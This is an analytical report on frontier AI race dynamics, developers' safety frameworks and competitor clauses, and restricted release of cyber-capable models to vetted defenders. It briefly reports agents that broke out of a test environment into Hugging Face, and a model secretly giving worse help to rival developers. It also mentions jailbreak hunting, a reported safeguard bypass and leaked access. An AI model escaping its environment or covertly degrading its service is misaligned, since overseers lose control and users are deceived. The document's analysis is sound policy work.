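Both models concern what companies know about each other's capabilities. A company considering a delay also wants to know about its rival's conduct, and transparency looks more useful for that. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) model two firms that choose their speed of development at every moment, while safety work advances at a fixed, slower pace. Whenever the leading firm's capability is ahead of safety, both firms risk a disaster that would permanently end their profits.

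They find the same three cases as in the simple model above. Let *v* be the speed of safety progress as a fraction of the fastest possible development speed, α the rate at which a firm's own progress raises its profit, and β the rate at which its rival's progress lowers it. If the risk of disaster is below (1 − *v*)(α − β), the firms can't sustain a safe pace. If it is above (1 − *v*)α, all-out racing by both is not an equilibrium, because at least one firm would gain by slowing down. Between these limits, either a safe pace or all-out racing can persist. Faster safety progress lowers both limits, so improving safeguards quickly also makes restraint easier to sustain.

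In one example from the middle range, slowing down against a rival that never does would earn the leader only about 1.5% less than racing, yet the leader still races. Both firms would be better off at the safe pace, but neither can bring it about by slowing down alone.

Fudenberg and Koh then suppose that firms see each other's models only some time after training. In the middle range, firms keep to the safe pace only if this lag is short enough, because a longer lag lets a firm that cheats in secret build a larger lead before its rival reacts. This matters in 2026 because the leading developers have unreleased models. But in their earlier *Racing to Ruin*, where stopping is permanent, quick detection can also backfire, because a firm that expects to learn at once of its rival's stop may prefer to let the rival stop first.

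Even a severe cyber-attack would probably not end both companies' profits permanently, as the disaster does in these models. The low-risk case in which firms can't sustain restraint therefore looks more realistic for cyber risk alone than for a loss of control over AI.

*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) tested how people behave in such races by pairing volunteers who repeatedly chose between a safe move of 1 step and an unsafe move of 1.5 steps. Unsafe moves earned more immediately but increased the player's own risk of a setback, up to a fixed maximum. Raising that maximum from 60% to 90% did not significantly change how often players took the risk, contrary to the preregistered hypothesis. In an exploratory analysis of 338 players, the odds of an unsafe move nearly doubled after the opponent had made one. Players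 who were ahead took fewer risks, but this was statistically significant in only one of the two fullest analyses. Volunteers playing for small sums are poor stand-ins for companies, but the result is a reason to doubt that raising *h* is enough when developers are reacting to their rivals.

### Release gaps, leads and money

Companies now release models so often that a developer can miss its chance to lead the field by delaying even briefly. According to one tracker cited by R&D World, the median gap between a leading developer's frontier releases has been 49 days so far in 2026, down from about 170 in 2023. The Chinese technology outlet 新智元, in *平均6天一个新旗舰！大模型更新快到人类跟不上了* (2026), counted 14 flagship models from OpenAI and Anthropic in the first 265 days of the year, or one every 19 days. On 22 September, both companies released new models. OpenAI halved its prices, and Anthropic's model cost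 40% less than the one it replaced.

These counts depend on what qualifies as a flagship. The last three models in Anthropic's Opus line came out 57 and 60 days apart, much slower than one every 19 days. The investor Tunguz (2026), in *The AI Colander*, calculates that the best model keeps its lead for 41 days on average, but elsewhere finds that the rate of releases has been flat since November 2025 and that the median time between large steps in capability is about three and a half months. Many releases are therefore small updates. A company can postpone one of those with little competitive loss, but it risks more by postponing a large step. Anthropic's six-week delay in pretraining was about as long as the average lead.

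Most of the rivals close enough to exploit a delay of a few weeks are American. Epoch AI estimates that Chinese models have trailed the American frontier by an average of seven months since 2023, and never by less than four. A six-week delay is much shorter than that lead, so the fear of losing to China is a better argument against a long unilateral pause than against a short delay.

Releasing a model late also makes it harder for a developer to keep its prices up, because it can charge much more than its competitors only while its model is clearly better. DeepSeek, a Chinese developer of open-weight models, cut the price of its V4-Pro to $0.87 per million output tokens while OpenAI was charging $30 for GPT-5.5, according to R&D World.

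Investors have a stake as well. Axios calls building AI data centres the most expensive infrastructure bet in history and reports that roughly 40% of the stock market depends on expectations about AI. Companies may even race against their own interest. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) studies a race to artificial general intelligence and finds that, above a critical market size, firms race even though reaching the goal has negative expected value for them, much as both developers in the left-hand column of the table end up with −4.

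It is less clear that a lost lead is permanent, because customers change models quickly. Cawley (2026), in *Teams are moving to new models almost as fast as labs release*, reports data from the software company Vercel showing that AI models have a half-life in use of six weeks. Some of this is customers moving to a newer model from the same company, but Tunguz finds that a model keeps at most about 40% of its customers to the fifth month, compared with roughly 90% for ordinary software companies. Customers who switch this easily can also switch back. Anthropic came from behind. The blogger nostalgebraist, in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, noted in November that OpenAI's rate of progress had about doubled in 2024, putting it in the lead, and that Anthropic's did the same in late 2025, putting it ahead of OpenAI.

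Askell and colleagues had already pointed out that the advantage of moving first may be weak or absent in AI, which would give companies less reason to cut corners. The 2026 figures suggest that *l* is modest for a single delay of a few weeks. They are much weaker evidence about a company that waits every time, or about a race in which each model helps to build the next.

### Competing on safety

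Amodei has long argued that competition can also push companies toward safer behavior, which he calls a "Race to the Top". In his account, a company shows that a responsible practice is workable, and the market then gives its rivals a reason to copy it. His November essay denies that this means building safe AI faster than others build unsafe AI. In the model, a reputation for care would win customers and staff for a developer that waits, which reduces *l*, and a careless developer would lose some of its gain, which reduces *g*. These effects would have to be large to make delay the best choice whatever rivals did. With *h* = 2, they would have to cut *g* by more than a third and *l* by more than half.

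Amodei's main evidence comes from hiring. Many of the thousands of candidates Anthropic has recruited chose it because of some responsible practice, and he asks those who accept to tell the companies they turned down. He writes that, almost without fail, those companies become much more interested in the practice after a few candidates do so. This is plausible, because skilled researchers are scarce and a company notices when it loses them. But Amodei is an interested party relying on recollection, and he doesn't name the practices or the companies. Mowshowitz, who likes the mechanism overall, points out that people who want a job at Anthropic have a reason to cite its safety practices even if something else decided their choice, which could mislead other employers.

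Anthropic and OpenAI have both limited powerful cyber models to approved partners since April. They may have copied each other to some extent, but they also faced the same danger and the same anxious officials, so it is hard to tell how much of the similarity is imitation.

Customers are a less promising source of pressure to delay a release than staff. A business that buys a coding model cares whether the model works and keeps its data safe. If a criminal uses the same model to attack a hospital, the harm falls on people who never bought it, so the business has little reason to pay extra for a version that came out six weeks later with better safeguards. A company can therefore compete on the kinds of safety its customers notice and still face pressure to release early.

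Amodei also concedes that a company has more influence on its rivals' safety practices when it is in the lead, but that being in the lead speeds up the whole field. He says Anthropic has made mistakes in handling this tension, and that it has at many points given up revenue or a substantial part of its lead for its mission. Mowshowitz replies that Anthropic is running two races, one on safety and one on capability, and drawing others into both, which is a bad trade-off if even the best safety standard is still far too low. He also points to Amodei's remark that the strategy works to some extent from second place. If so, a company could set an example on safety without also trying to have the most capable model.

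## What developers promised, and the clauses about competitors

Before they had any dangerous models, the leading developers promised in their safety frameworks to hold such models back until the required protections were ready. In 2023 nobody at OpenAI or Anthropic could know how much a six-week delay would hurt their company in 2026, so they could write the rules without a particular product or rival in mind.

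The frameworks of OpenAI and Anthropic differ a good deal on what happens when a rival takes fewer precautions.

### OpenAI's procedure

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) deals only with what the company calls severe harm: the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. It sets thresholds for cyber-attack, biological and chemical weapons, and AI self-improvement. A new frontier model goes through these steps:

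1. Staff run automated tests, with warning levels set beforehand, and write up the results in a Capabilities Report.
2. The Safety Advisory Group, a panel of OpenAI leaders from across the company, decides whether the model has crossed a threshold. It can also ask for a deeper study, for example by human experts.
3. If the model has crossed one, staff write a Safeguards Report on the ways it could cause severe harm, the protection against each, and the risk that remains.
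4. The group recommends release, asks for more tests of the safeguards, or proposes stronger ones.
5. The chief executive, or someone the chief executive designates, decides.
6. The board's Safety and Security Committee can review the decision, and the board can reverse it.

The advisory group has little power of its own. OpenAI's leadership appoints the group's members for one-year terms, chooses its chair and can decide without it. Leadership can also accept whatever risk remains. Only the board can overrule the chief executive, and it does not have to review a release beforehand. Employees can ask for a summary of the test results and the group's recommendation, and can report suspected violations.

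If a model is rated High for cyber-attack capability, OpenAI must have safeguards against misuse before releasing it outside the company. It can defend those safeguards on one or more of three grounds: users can't get the model to do harm, monitoring will catch misuse in time, or the people with access can be trusted. So releasing a model only to vetted defenders might satisfy the rule even if the model were easy to misuse.

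A High rating in cyber, unlike one in the other two fields, also requires safeguards against the model's own misbehaviour before large-scale use inside OpenAI. An early commentary, *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, said the attention to internal use was much better than in the previous version. But it concluded that the framework "isn't much of a commitment", because the sections on safeguards generally don't say how sure OpenAI has to be that they work. The July accident exposed another gap, because the agents that broke into Hugging Face were taking a test, which does not clearly count as "large-scale internal deployment". OpenAI later acknowledged that its monitoring had not covered every run in which models used tools.

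At the Critical level, OpenAI needs safeguards during development as well. In April 2025 it had not yet decided what those should be, so under the framework it must halt further development until it has specified safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard. OpenAI writes that standard, so it also decides when the halt ends.

OpenAI expected to update the framework before any of its models became Critical, but it does not seem to have done so. The April 2025 version appears to be the latest, and OpenAI used that version's definition when it rated Astra Critical in September. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported in August that a rewrite was under way. OpenAI did announce stricter security and monitoring rules that month, which could generously be counted as the missing standard. Even so, the company was still working out its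 rules for Critical models when it already had a model that might be one, which an advance promise is supposed to prevent.

### When a rival is less careful

The framework also has a *competitor clause*, a provision that lets a developer relax its own rules because of what rivals do. If another company develops or releases a model with High or Critical capability and lacks comparable safeguards, OpenAI may lower the safeguards it requires in that field. It must first "rigorously confirm" the facts, and then three conditions apply:

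- the change does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm;
- OpenAI publicly acknowledges the change;
- OpenAI's safeguards stay more protective than the rival's, and it shares information to support this.

The clause covers safeguards and doesn't mention timing, but a company that is holding back a model until its safeguards are ready can release it sooner if it needs fewer of them.

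Standards could not fall very far under such a clause if every developer had one. If OpenAI lowered its safeguards to just above a rival's, the rival could not cite OpenAI as a reason to lower its own, because OpenAI would still be the more careful company. Standards could fall further if a developer, most obviously one that releases open-weight models, had no clause and hardly any safeguards. If open-weight models stay as close to the frontier as AISI found them in July, OpenAI could have grounds to invoke the clause for a given capability within months of reaching it.

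Rivals can also affect the outcome less visibly. When the advisory group judges whether safeguards are sufficient, it considers the "baseline risk" from other companies' models that have crossed the same thresholds. The three conditions do not apply to that judgement, so a careless rival could make OpenAI's existing safeguards look good enough without OpenAI invoking the clause. An attentive reader might notice, because the company promises to publish its reasoning for major releases.

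### The promise Anthropic withdrew

Anthropic used to promise more than it does now. According to *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research centre GovAI, the original Responsible Scaling Policy of September 2023 committed Anthropic to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate protections in place before its models reached the next level of capability. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) still called this a public commitment "not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without measures to keep the risk acceptable. But a footnote already said that Anthropic might lower its required safeguards if another frontier developer passed a capability threshold, or was about to, without equivalent safeguards.

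Anthropic replaced its earlier policy on 24 February 2026. The new policy separates what the company will do regardless of its rivals from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Most of the stricter protections are in the second group, and Anthropic says it can't commit to those on its own. In place of the pause, it promises a Frontier Safety Roadmap with public, non-binding goals, and a Risk Report every three to six months that explains why the benefits of its models justify the risks.

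Anthropic (2026) gave several reasons. Its thresholds had proved much more ambiguous than it expected. Its models passed most of the quick biology tests, so it could no longer argue that the risk was low, but those tests could not show that the risk was high either. Longer laboratory studies took so much time that stronger models were out before the results came in. Governments had been slow to act. Some of the protections planned for later levels might also be impossible for one company to provide alone. The research organisation RAND had judged that the highest standard of security for model weights was "currently not possible" and would probably need help from the national security community.

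But ambiguity is a strange reason to drop a commitment to pause. Under the old policy, Anthropic added the safeguards anyway in doubtful cases, and it says that this worked, at a reasonable cost, in May 2025. Ambiguity did weaken its case for asking other companies and governments to act. Its inability to meet the highest standards alone is a better reason, and so is the collective action problem from the previous section. Anthropic argues that if a careful developer stops and the others go on, those with the weakest protections set the pace, and the careful one loses its ability to do safety research. In a shorter version given to Business Insider and quoted by Firstpost, the company cited "heightened competition" and the lack of effective regulation.

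Critics were not persuaded. The Wall Street Journal reported in its headline that Anthropic was "dialing back" its commitments under competitive pressure. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, thezvi called this oversimplified but not wrong. According to thezvi, many outsiders who follow the company closely think it broke its word, and some now regard all such promises by AI companies as worthless. Other developers may see little reason to make a commitment that Anthropic couldn't keep.

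Whether Anthropic broke a promise depends on what people took the promise to be. It had always called the policy a living document, and it made the change before reaching the levels it was worried about, so it did not violate a rule in force. But the point of promising to pause was to bind the company when pausing became difficult. If Anthropic can amend the promise as that moment approaches, outsiders can't rely on the promise. Anthropic had set a small precedent in May 2025, the month it first activated its stricter safeguards, by narrowing the accompanying security standard so that the standard no longer had to stop sophisticated insiders. It argued that the main danger at that level came from large numbers of users getting past the safeguards, and that few employees would be able to steal a model.

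The change also makes it harder for outsiders to tell whether Anthropic has broken its policy. In October 2024 Anthropic (2026) admitted that it had finished a round of tests three days after its three-month deadline and had omitted some standard techniques. These lapses were minor, but the missed deadline was indisputable. The company then extended the interval to six months. The current policy instead calls for a "strong argument" that risks are under control, and people can disagree indefinitely about whether an argument is strong.

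### Anthropic's conditional commitments

The July version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) keeps a commitment to delay in two situations. If Anthropic has, or will soon have, a "highly capable" model and clear evidence that no competitor is close to one, it will delay development and deployment as needed until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer thinks it has a significant lead. If it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make that argument, it will delay until its own protections are at least as good as theirs.

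The policy contains no commitment to delay in the more likely case that lies between these two, where several companies are close together and at least one of them is careless. One commitment requires clear evidence that no competitor is near, which Anthropic will seldom have because the leading American companies are so close together. The other no longer applies if even one competitor has weak protections. In April Anthropic clarified that it remains free to pause whenever it sees fit, as every company is, and in the July text it added that it "would strongly consider" doing so to make its models safer.

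The policy commits Anthropic to even less on cyber-attack. "Highly capable" refers to a model that crosses the threshold for automating AI research, so skill at hacking does not trigger either commitment. The table of thresholds covers chemical and biological weapons, sabotage by AI systems and automated research. It has no entry for cyber-attack and does not include the two cyber tiers that Anthropic applied to Mythos 5. When the company restricted Mythos Preview in April, it was apparently using its own judgement rather than applying a threshold from this policy.

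| | OpenAI, April 2025 | Anthropic, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Cyber thresholds | High and Critical | None in the policy's table |
| If safeguards fall short | No release at High; at Critical, safeguards during development too | Risk Report must explain why benefits justify the risk |
| If a rival is careless | May relax safeguards, on three conditions | No commitment to delay |
| If rivals' safeguards are unknown | Safeguards remain compulsory | No commitment to delay, unless clearly in the lead |
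| Who decides | Chief executive or a delegate | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer |
| Who can overrule or must agree | Board can reverse | Board and trust must approve if the case relies heavily on rivals' risks |

The row on unknown safeguards probably matters most in practice, because companies rarely know how well a rival protects an unreleased model. OpenAI may relax only after proving that a rival is careless, while Anthropic must wait only if it has strong evidence about its rivals. Anthropic concedes that in many cases it will not have enough information to tell.

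Anthropic's procedure is also stricter because it can require the chief executive to involve the board, whereas OpenAI's competitor clause requires no board vote. If Anthropic's argument for going ahead rests largely on *marginal risk*, meaning the risk its models add to that already posed by other companies' models, the chief executive cannot approve the Risk Report without the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body. The report must also describe how Anthropic compares with its competitors and what it has done to encourage regulation.

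### Other developers and the law

Google and Meta belong to the Frontier Model Forum, whose members have all published frameworks that name advanced cyber threats as a key risk. Anthropic says that OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within months of its first Responsible Scaling Policy. OpenAI drew partly on Meta's framework when it chose criteria for the dangers it tracks. The companies have evidently read one another's rules, which is some support for Amodei's "Race to the Top", but it also means that one company's retreat can spread to the others.

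California's SB 53 requires frontier developers to publish a framework for assessing and managing catastrophic risks. Anthropic says New York's RAISE Act imposes a similar requirement.

In May, OpenAI wrote a separate document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, to comply with the Californian law and the European Union's code of practice. In some ways it is stricter than the voluntary Preparedness Framework. It covers single incidents that cause more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage, and it has no competitor clause. If the remaining risk is above acceptable levels, OpenAI may not deploy the model without further protections. The company must also publish and justify any material change within 30 days. But OpenAI decides what is acceptable, and the document has no rule for halting development, although its top cyber tier repeats the definition of Critical almost word for word. OpenAI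 designates this document as its framework under Californian law, so any legal force the statute gives to a framework applies to the Governance Framework. The promise to halt at Critical is in the Preparedness Framework, which OpenAI (2026) describes as going beyond what the law requires.

The firm commitments in the voluntary texts are mostly procedural: the companies will run the tests, write the reports, show them to certain people and publish a version. Anthropic will commission an outside review roughly once a year, but only of whether it followed the procedure. Both companies let their own executives decide whether a model is safe enough to release, subject to the boards' powers.

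### Whether the competitor clauses are reasonable

The case for taking rivals into account is strongest for misuse, because safeguards on one model prevent few attacks if criminals can already get an equally capable model that has none. An unconditional promise can even reward a careless rival, which knows that the careful company will stop and leave the market to it.

The same reasoning fails for accidents inside a company. A rival's poor security does not make OpenAI's own agents less likely to break out of a test environment, so the two risks add together. OpenAI's first condition should prevent it from relaxing its internal controls on these grounds, because doing so would increase the overall risk. Anthropic's definition of marginal risk would be better if it made this distinction.

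As written, OpenAI's clause is a fairly prudent exception to a real rule. Its weakness is that OpenAI itself judges whether the conditions hold, just as it judges whether its safeguards are sufficient. Anthropic's revision went further by making the rule itself apply only when rivals are far behind or all behaving well. This greatly weakened the promise to pause, and the company was open about it.

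A conditional promise can still be useful. In an assurance game, a public statement such as "we will wait if you do" should make other developers more willing to wait, provided each company can see what safeguards the others have. Anthropic's policy calls for strong evidence about every relevant competitor's safeguards but doesn't name anyone responsible for providing it.

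## Giving a powerful model to selected defenders first

Developers held back finished models years before they wrote safety frameworks. OpenAI did so in 2019 with GPT-2, which could write passable English but posed no threat to computer networks.

### GPT-2 and the first Claude

OpenAI announced GPT-2 on 14 February 2019. The model had 1.5 billion parameters, the internal numbers that training adjusts, and was trained on eight million web pages to predict the next word in a text. OpenAI feared that people would use it to write fake news, impersonate others online and mass-produce spam, so at first it published only a small version with 124 million parameters. It released a version with 355 million parameters in May, one with 774 million in August and the full model on 5 November. In the meantime, OpenAI watched for misuse and let a few universities study the larger versions.

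The universities found some grounds for concern. Researchers at the Middlebury Institute showed that extremists could retrain the model to write propaganda for their own ideology. In a Cornell study, readers gave text from the full model a credibility score of 6.91 out of 10, only slightly more than the 6.72 they gave the August version. By November OpenAI had seen people discuss misuse online but had found no strong evidence of actual misuse. It published its conclusions in *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (2019).

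It is hard to learn much from that result. OpenAI may have overestimated the danger, the delay may have given people time to prepare, or some misuse may have gone unnoticed because spammers don't disclose their tools. In any case, OpenAI could not have kept the full model exclusive for much longer. In August 2019, two graduate students from Brown University published their own model of the same size, trained with about $50,000 of cloud computing.

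Anthropic held back its first model for a different reason. Former OpenAI employees, including Amodei, a co-author of the GPT-2 paper, founded the company in 2021. According to Anthropic's *Core Views on AI Safety* (2023), it trained the first version of Claude in the spring of 2022 and chose to use it for safety research instead of releasing it. OpenAI launched ChatGPT roughly six months later, on 30 November. Anthropic released Claude in March 2023, when the gap between its model and publicly available models was smaller.

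Anthropic delayed its release mainly because it worried about speeding up the race between developers. Waiting for this reason can postpone a race only until another company starts it, as OpenAI did with ChatGPT. Anthropic's delay may have postponed the race by up to half a year, and it let OpenAI become the first company most people associated with AI chatbots.

### Claude Mythos Preview and Project Glasswing

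The public first learned of Mythos in March 2026, when Fortune (2026) found a draft blog post that Anthropic had accidentally left open to the public. The draft described the unreleased model as far ahead of all others in cyber capabilities. Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April and said it did not plan to make the model generally available.

Anthropic attributed the decision to the large jump in the model's capabilities. It did not yet have safeguards that could detect and block the most dangerous outputs, and it planned to try new ones first on a weaker Opus model, where a failure would do less harm. It also expected other developers to reach the same level soon, and some of them might have no interest in safeguards. Anthropic said its Responsible Scaling Policy did not require the restriction.

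While withholding Mythos Preview from general release, Anthropic gave it to organisations that would use it to find and fix flaws in their own software, under a programme called Project Glasswing. Neither earlier delay had involved putting the withheld model to use on any scale. The eleven launch partners were Amazon Web Services, Apple, Broadcom, Cisco, CrowdStrike, Google, JPMorganChase, the Linux Foundation, Microsoft, Nvidia and Palo Alto Networks. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also got access.

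Anthropic promised participants up to $100 million in usage credits. Once these ran out, participants would pay $25 per million input tokens and $125 per million output tokens. Anthropic also donated $4 million to open-source security organisations, which support software whose code anyone may read and reuse. Participants were to share what they learned with one another where they could, and Anthropic promised to report publicly within 90 days.

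On 2 June Anthropic added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries to Project Glasswing, many of them in power, water, healthcare and communications. Each had to meet Anthropic's security requirements before it got the model. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) estimates that, for most partners, a major attack on their code could affect over 100 million people.

### More flaws than people could fix

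By 22 May, Anthropic and its first partners had found more than 10,000 flaws they rated high or critical in severity. Several partners told Anthropic they were finding bugs more than ten times as fast as before. Cloudflare, whose network carries much of the world's web traffic, found 2,000 bugs, 400 of them serious. Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in a single version of Firefox.

Anthropic also scanned over 1,000 open-source projects itself with Mythos Preview, which flagged 23,019 possible flaws and rated 6,202 of them high or critical. Security firms, and in a few cases Anthropic's own staff, checked 1,752 of those 6,202. About 91% were real, but only 62% were as serious as rated, so the model's raw counts considerably overstate the danger.

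Repairs came much more slowly. By 22 May, maintainers had fixed 75 of the 530 serious open-source flaws that Anthropic had reported. Some of the delay was normal, because industry convention gives them 90 days before a flaw becomes public and most of the reports were recent. But some maintainers had asked Anthropic to report flaws more slowly because they couldn't write fixes fast enough.

Later figures show whether they caught up. *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard* (Coopersmith, 2026), a May post to a security mailing list, reproduces the count for flaws of every severity, and Anthropic (2026) has since updated that count.

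| Flaws in open-source software, all severities | 22 May | 2 November |
|---|---|---|
| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Projects concerned | 281 | 680 |
| Known to be fixed | 97 | 629 |
| Not known to be fixed | 1,499 | 4,458 |

The share of reported flaws that had been fixed doubled, from 6% to 12%, but the number still waiting for a fix tripled. The true backlog is somewhat smaller than the table suggests, because maintainers sometimes fix a flaw without announcing it and may decide that a real flaw isn't worth fixing. Nearly two-thirds of the November reports also went to maintainers without an independent check, so some are probably false alarms.

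Many more possible flaws never reached a maintainer. Anthropic's models had flagged almost 38,000 by November, and people have to review most of them before Anthropic can report them. VulnCheck, a company that tracks software flaws, examined Anthropic's published ledger when Anthropic had reported less than a tenth of its findings. It identified 18 flaws that maintainers had fixed before Anthropic told them. The early fixes were harmless in themselves, but they mean other people were finding the same flaws while Anthropic's reports were waiting in a queue, and some could have been attackers.

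### How the restriction ended, in part

On 9 June, nine weeks after refusing general release, Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 for everyone. Fable 5 has the same underlying model as Mythos 5, which went only to Glasswing participants, but Fable 5 has more safeguards switched on. Misuse classifiers redirect questions about hacking, biology or chemistry to the weaker Claude Opus 4.8. Anthropic says this happens in fewer than 5% of sessions. It would happen much more often to security professionals.

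Anthropic said its safeguards had become strong enough for general release. With the classifiers set to block, Fable made no progress on Anthropic's cyber tests, although nobody was trying to evade the classifiers in those runs. Participants in a bug bounty spent over 1,000 hours looking for a *universal jailbreak*, a trick that gets past the safeguards on a wide range of requests, and found none, but the AI Security Institute made progress towards one in a short initial test. Anthropic concedes that it probably can't prevent such jailbreaks altogether. It aims to make them slow and expensive enough that it can catch people before they do large-scale damage, so it now keeps all traffic on these models for 30 days, including traffic from business customers.

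When Anthropic expanded Glasswing on 2 June, it wrote that neither it nor, to its knowledge, any other developer had yet built the safeguards needed for a general release. A week later it said it had them. The two statements are easier to reconcile given that on 2 June Anthropic wanted safeguards that were both strong and precise, and Fable's were strong but imprecise. Anthropic admitted that they blocked harmless work and were stricter than ideal, and said it had accepted this to release the model quickly. So the engineering had improved, but Anthropic had also decided to accept some customer frustration for a while.

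Someone, apparently at Amazon, soon reported a way past the safeguards. The US government then ordered Anthropic to cut off access for all foreign nationals, which led the company to suspend both models for every customer. According to Stratechery's *Anthropic's Safety Superpower*, Anthropic replied that the method had exposed only a few minor, already known flaws that other public models could find. The company later restored both models.

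The restriction has never ended for the most dangerous functions. Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) describes the same division in September, with Fable 5.1 on general sale and Mythos 5.1 limited to vetted partners. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* shows that the newest Mythos is also available only to vetted organisations.

### OpenAI's trusted-access programmes

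OpenAI did not withhold a whole model in the spring. It sold its main model to everyone with the usual safeguards and reserved less guarded versions for people it had vetted. In May, CyberScoop described three levels:

- ordinary GPT-5.5, for general business and software work;
- GPT-5.5 with Trusted Access for Cyber, for security professionals who analyse malware or check fixes, for example;
- GPT-5.5-Cyber, a preview of the most capable version, for specialised work under controlled conditions.

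In August OpenAI reorganised its restricted access levels. Daybreak Blue offers GPT-5.6 Sol with its safeguards adjusted for authorised defensive work. Daybreak Red offers specialised models for riskier tasks. One of them, GPT-5.6-Cyber, handles exploit-development requests that a general-purpose model often refuses, according to Morris in *Daybreak Blue and Red Give Defenders New Access to Frontier AI*. A typical user of Daybreak Red would be a firm hired by a company to attack that company's own systems.

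OpenAI also let sixteen security and consulting companies, including Accenture, IBM, CrowdStrike and Cloudflare, build these models into services they sell. Customers of those services never get access to the model itself. OpenAI's *Putting frontier cyber models in more trusted hands* (2026) lists identity checks, an agreed scope for each test, logging and human oversight as possible conditions.

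Anthropic did the same eleven days later. Its *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) explains that the greatest danger comes from users who can talk to the model directly and steer it. Users of a product that returns only proposed fixes or security alerts cannot ask for an exploit. Customers on Anthropic's Enterprise plan could therefore have Mythos 5 scan their code through a tool called Claude Security, without joining Glasswing.

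This should work well for private code, which an outsider can't submit. It protects open-source code less, because anyone can copy a public project and present it as their own. An attacker who did this would get a description of the flaw but would still have to write the exploit, perhaps with a weaker model. Anthropic says it and its partners check that the model stays within its intended task, and the protection depends heavily on how good those checks are.

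By the autumn the two companies had adopted nearly the same system. Both sell a guarded version to the public, offer less guarded ones to vetted professionals, and give other customers results through security products. Glasswing participants have moved into the "Specialized Access" tier of Anthropic's verification programme, and security teams can apply for the level they need.

### Who chooses the defenders

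These programmes give Anthropic and OpenAI considerable influence over the security industry. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) reports that organisations spent two months lobbying Anthropic for Mythos Preview. A security firm with access can find flaws that its competitors can't and sell a better product, so a decision about safety also affects which firms win customers. Axios adds that selective access lets the two developers earn money from capabilities they consider too dangerous to sell openly.

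Anthropic had business ties to some of the organisations it picked. Amazon and Google have both invested in the company and sell its models through their cloud services. CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks compete with many security firms that were not on the launch list. Madhavi Singh warns in *The Antitrust Risks of Anthropic’s Project Glasswing* that the consortium could break competition law, and she wants regulators to make sure it does not become cover for a cartel.

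Still, a neutral official drawing up the list in April would probably have chosen many of the same names. A fix in Windows, Chrome or the Linux kernel protects hundreds of millions of people outside Glasswing, and only those who maintain the software can issue it. The case for including the security vendors is weaker, because a developer could have offered them access on equal terms. Anthropic suggested in April that an independent body might eventually be the best home for such projects. The application process it launched in October is more open than private lobbying, but Anthropic still decides who qualifies.

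Rival AI developers have a further reason to distrust the companies that control access. At launch, Fable 5 was designed to give worse help to people building competing frontier models, without telling them. Anthropic said less careful developers might use the model to speed up their work, and estimated that the measure would affect only about 0.03% of traffic. It soon changed the policy so that Opus 4.8 answers such requests and the user is told, according to Stratechery. But customers who learn that a developer was willing to secretly degrade a product may question its other access decisions.

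### Maintainers, banks and governments outside the programme

Volunteers who maintain open-source software could apply for access through a separate Anthropic scheme, and many received reports about their code without having to run the model. Their difficulty is finding time to deal with the reports, since a volunteer may have a few hours at the weekend, while a large company can assign paid engineers. Business customers using Opus 4.7, an ordinary public model, fixed over 2,100 flaws in three weeks, many more than open-source maintainers had fixed by then with Mythos Preview's reports. Anthropic attributes much of the difference to companies fixing their own code.

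Both developers have since offered more help. In August, Anthropic set up a $35 million fund for organisations that fix open-source software or automate that work. OpenAI has offered $1 billion in credits for Daybreak, with priority for water and electricity suppliers, local governments, community banks, nonprofits and open-source projects, according to TechRepublic's *OpenAI Commits $1B to Put Daybreak AI in Defenders’ Hands*. Nearly all of this help is credit for using the companies' own models. The credit helps maintainers draft fixes with a model, but it doesn't pay anyone to check whether a fix breaks something else. Anthropic's $4 million donation in April was cash, so it could have been used to pay people.

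A bank or ministry outside the programme benefits when Microsoft or Cisco repairs a product it uses, provided it installs the update promptly. But nobody with access was checking the software it wrote for itself, such as an old payment system. JPMorganChase was the only bank that Anthropic named at launch, although at least one other had joined by late May. Banks without access had to secure their own code with weaker models that spring. Since August, Mythos 5 has been available to scan that code for any of them with an Enterprise plan.

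Even parts of the US government had to wait for access. According to Tech Brew (2026), Axios reported in April that the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, which helps protect American civilian networks, did not have Mythos Preview. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing cybersecurity program to 150 more organizations* (2026) cites a Financial Times report that NATO and the European Union's cybersecurity agency had access by early June.

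The June suspension exposed a risk for foreign participants. A European power company that relied on Mythos 5 for its defence could lose access overnight because of a decision made in Washington without its own government's involvement. Such a company would be wise to keep a second tool ready, even a worse one.

### Whether restricted access stays restricted

Outsiders got into Mythos Preview on the day Anthropic announced it, according to a Bloomberg story summarised in *A group of users leaked Anthropic’s AI model Mythos* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026). A handful of people in a private chat group guessed the model's online location using leaked information about Anthropic's past practices. One of them worked for an Anthropic contractor and already had some access. The group had been using the model continuously for about two weeks when Bloomberg published the story, though not for cyber-attacks.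 Anthropic said it was investigating a report of access through a supplier's systems and had no evidence that its own were affected.

David Lindner, the security chief of the software company Contrast Security, thought a leak was inevitable because thousands of people at the partner companies probably had access. He also said that if a random chat group could get in, China already had. He offered no evidence for the claim about China, but his reasoning about the number of people with access is sound. If each of 5,000 users had a one in 10,000 chance of leaking access in a given month, the chance of at least one leak that month would be about 40%. Glasswing then grew from about 50 organisations to some 200.

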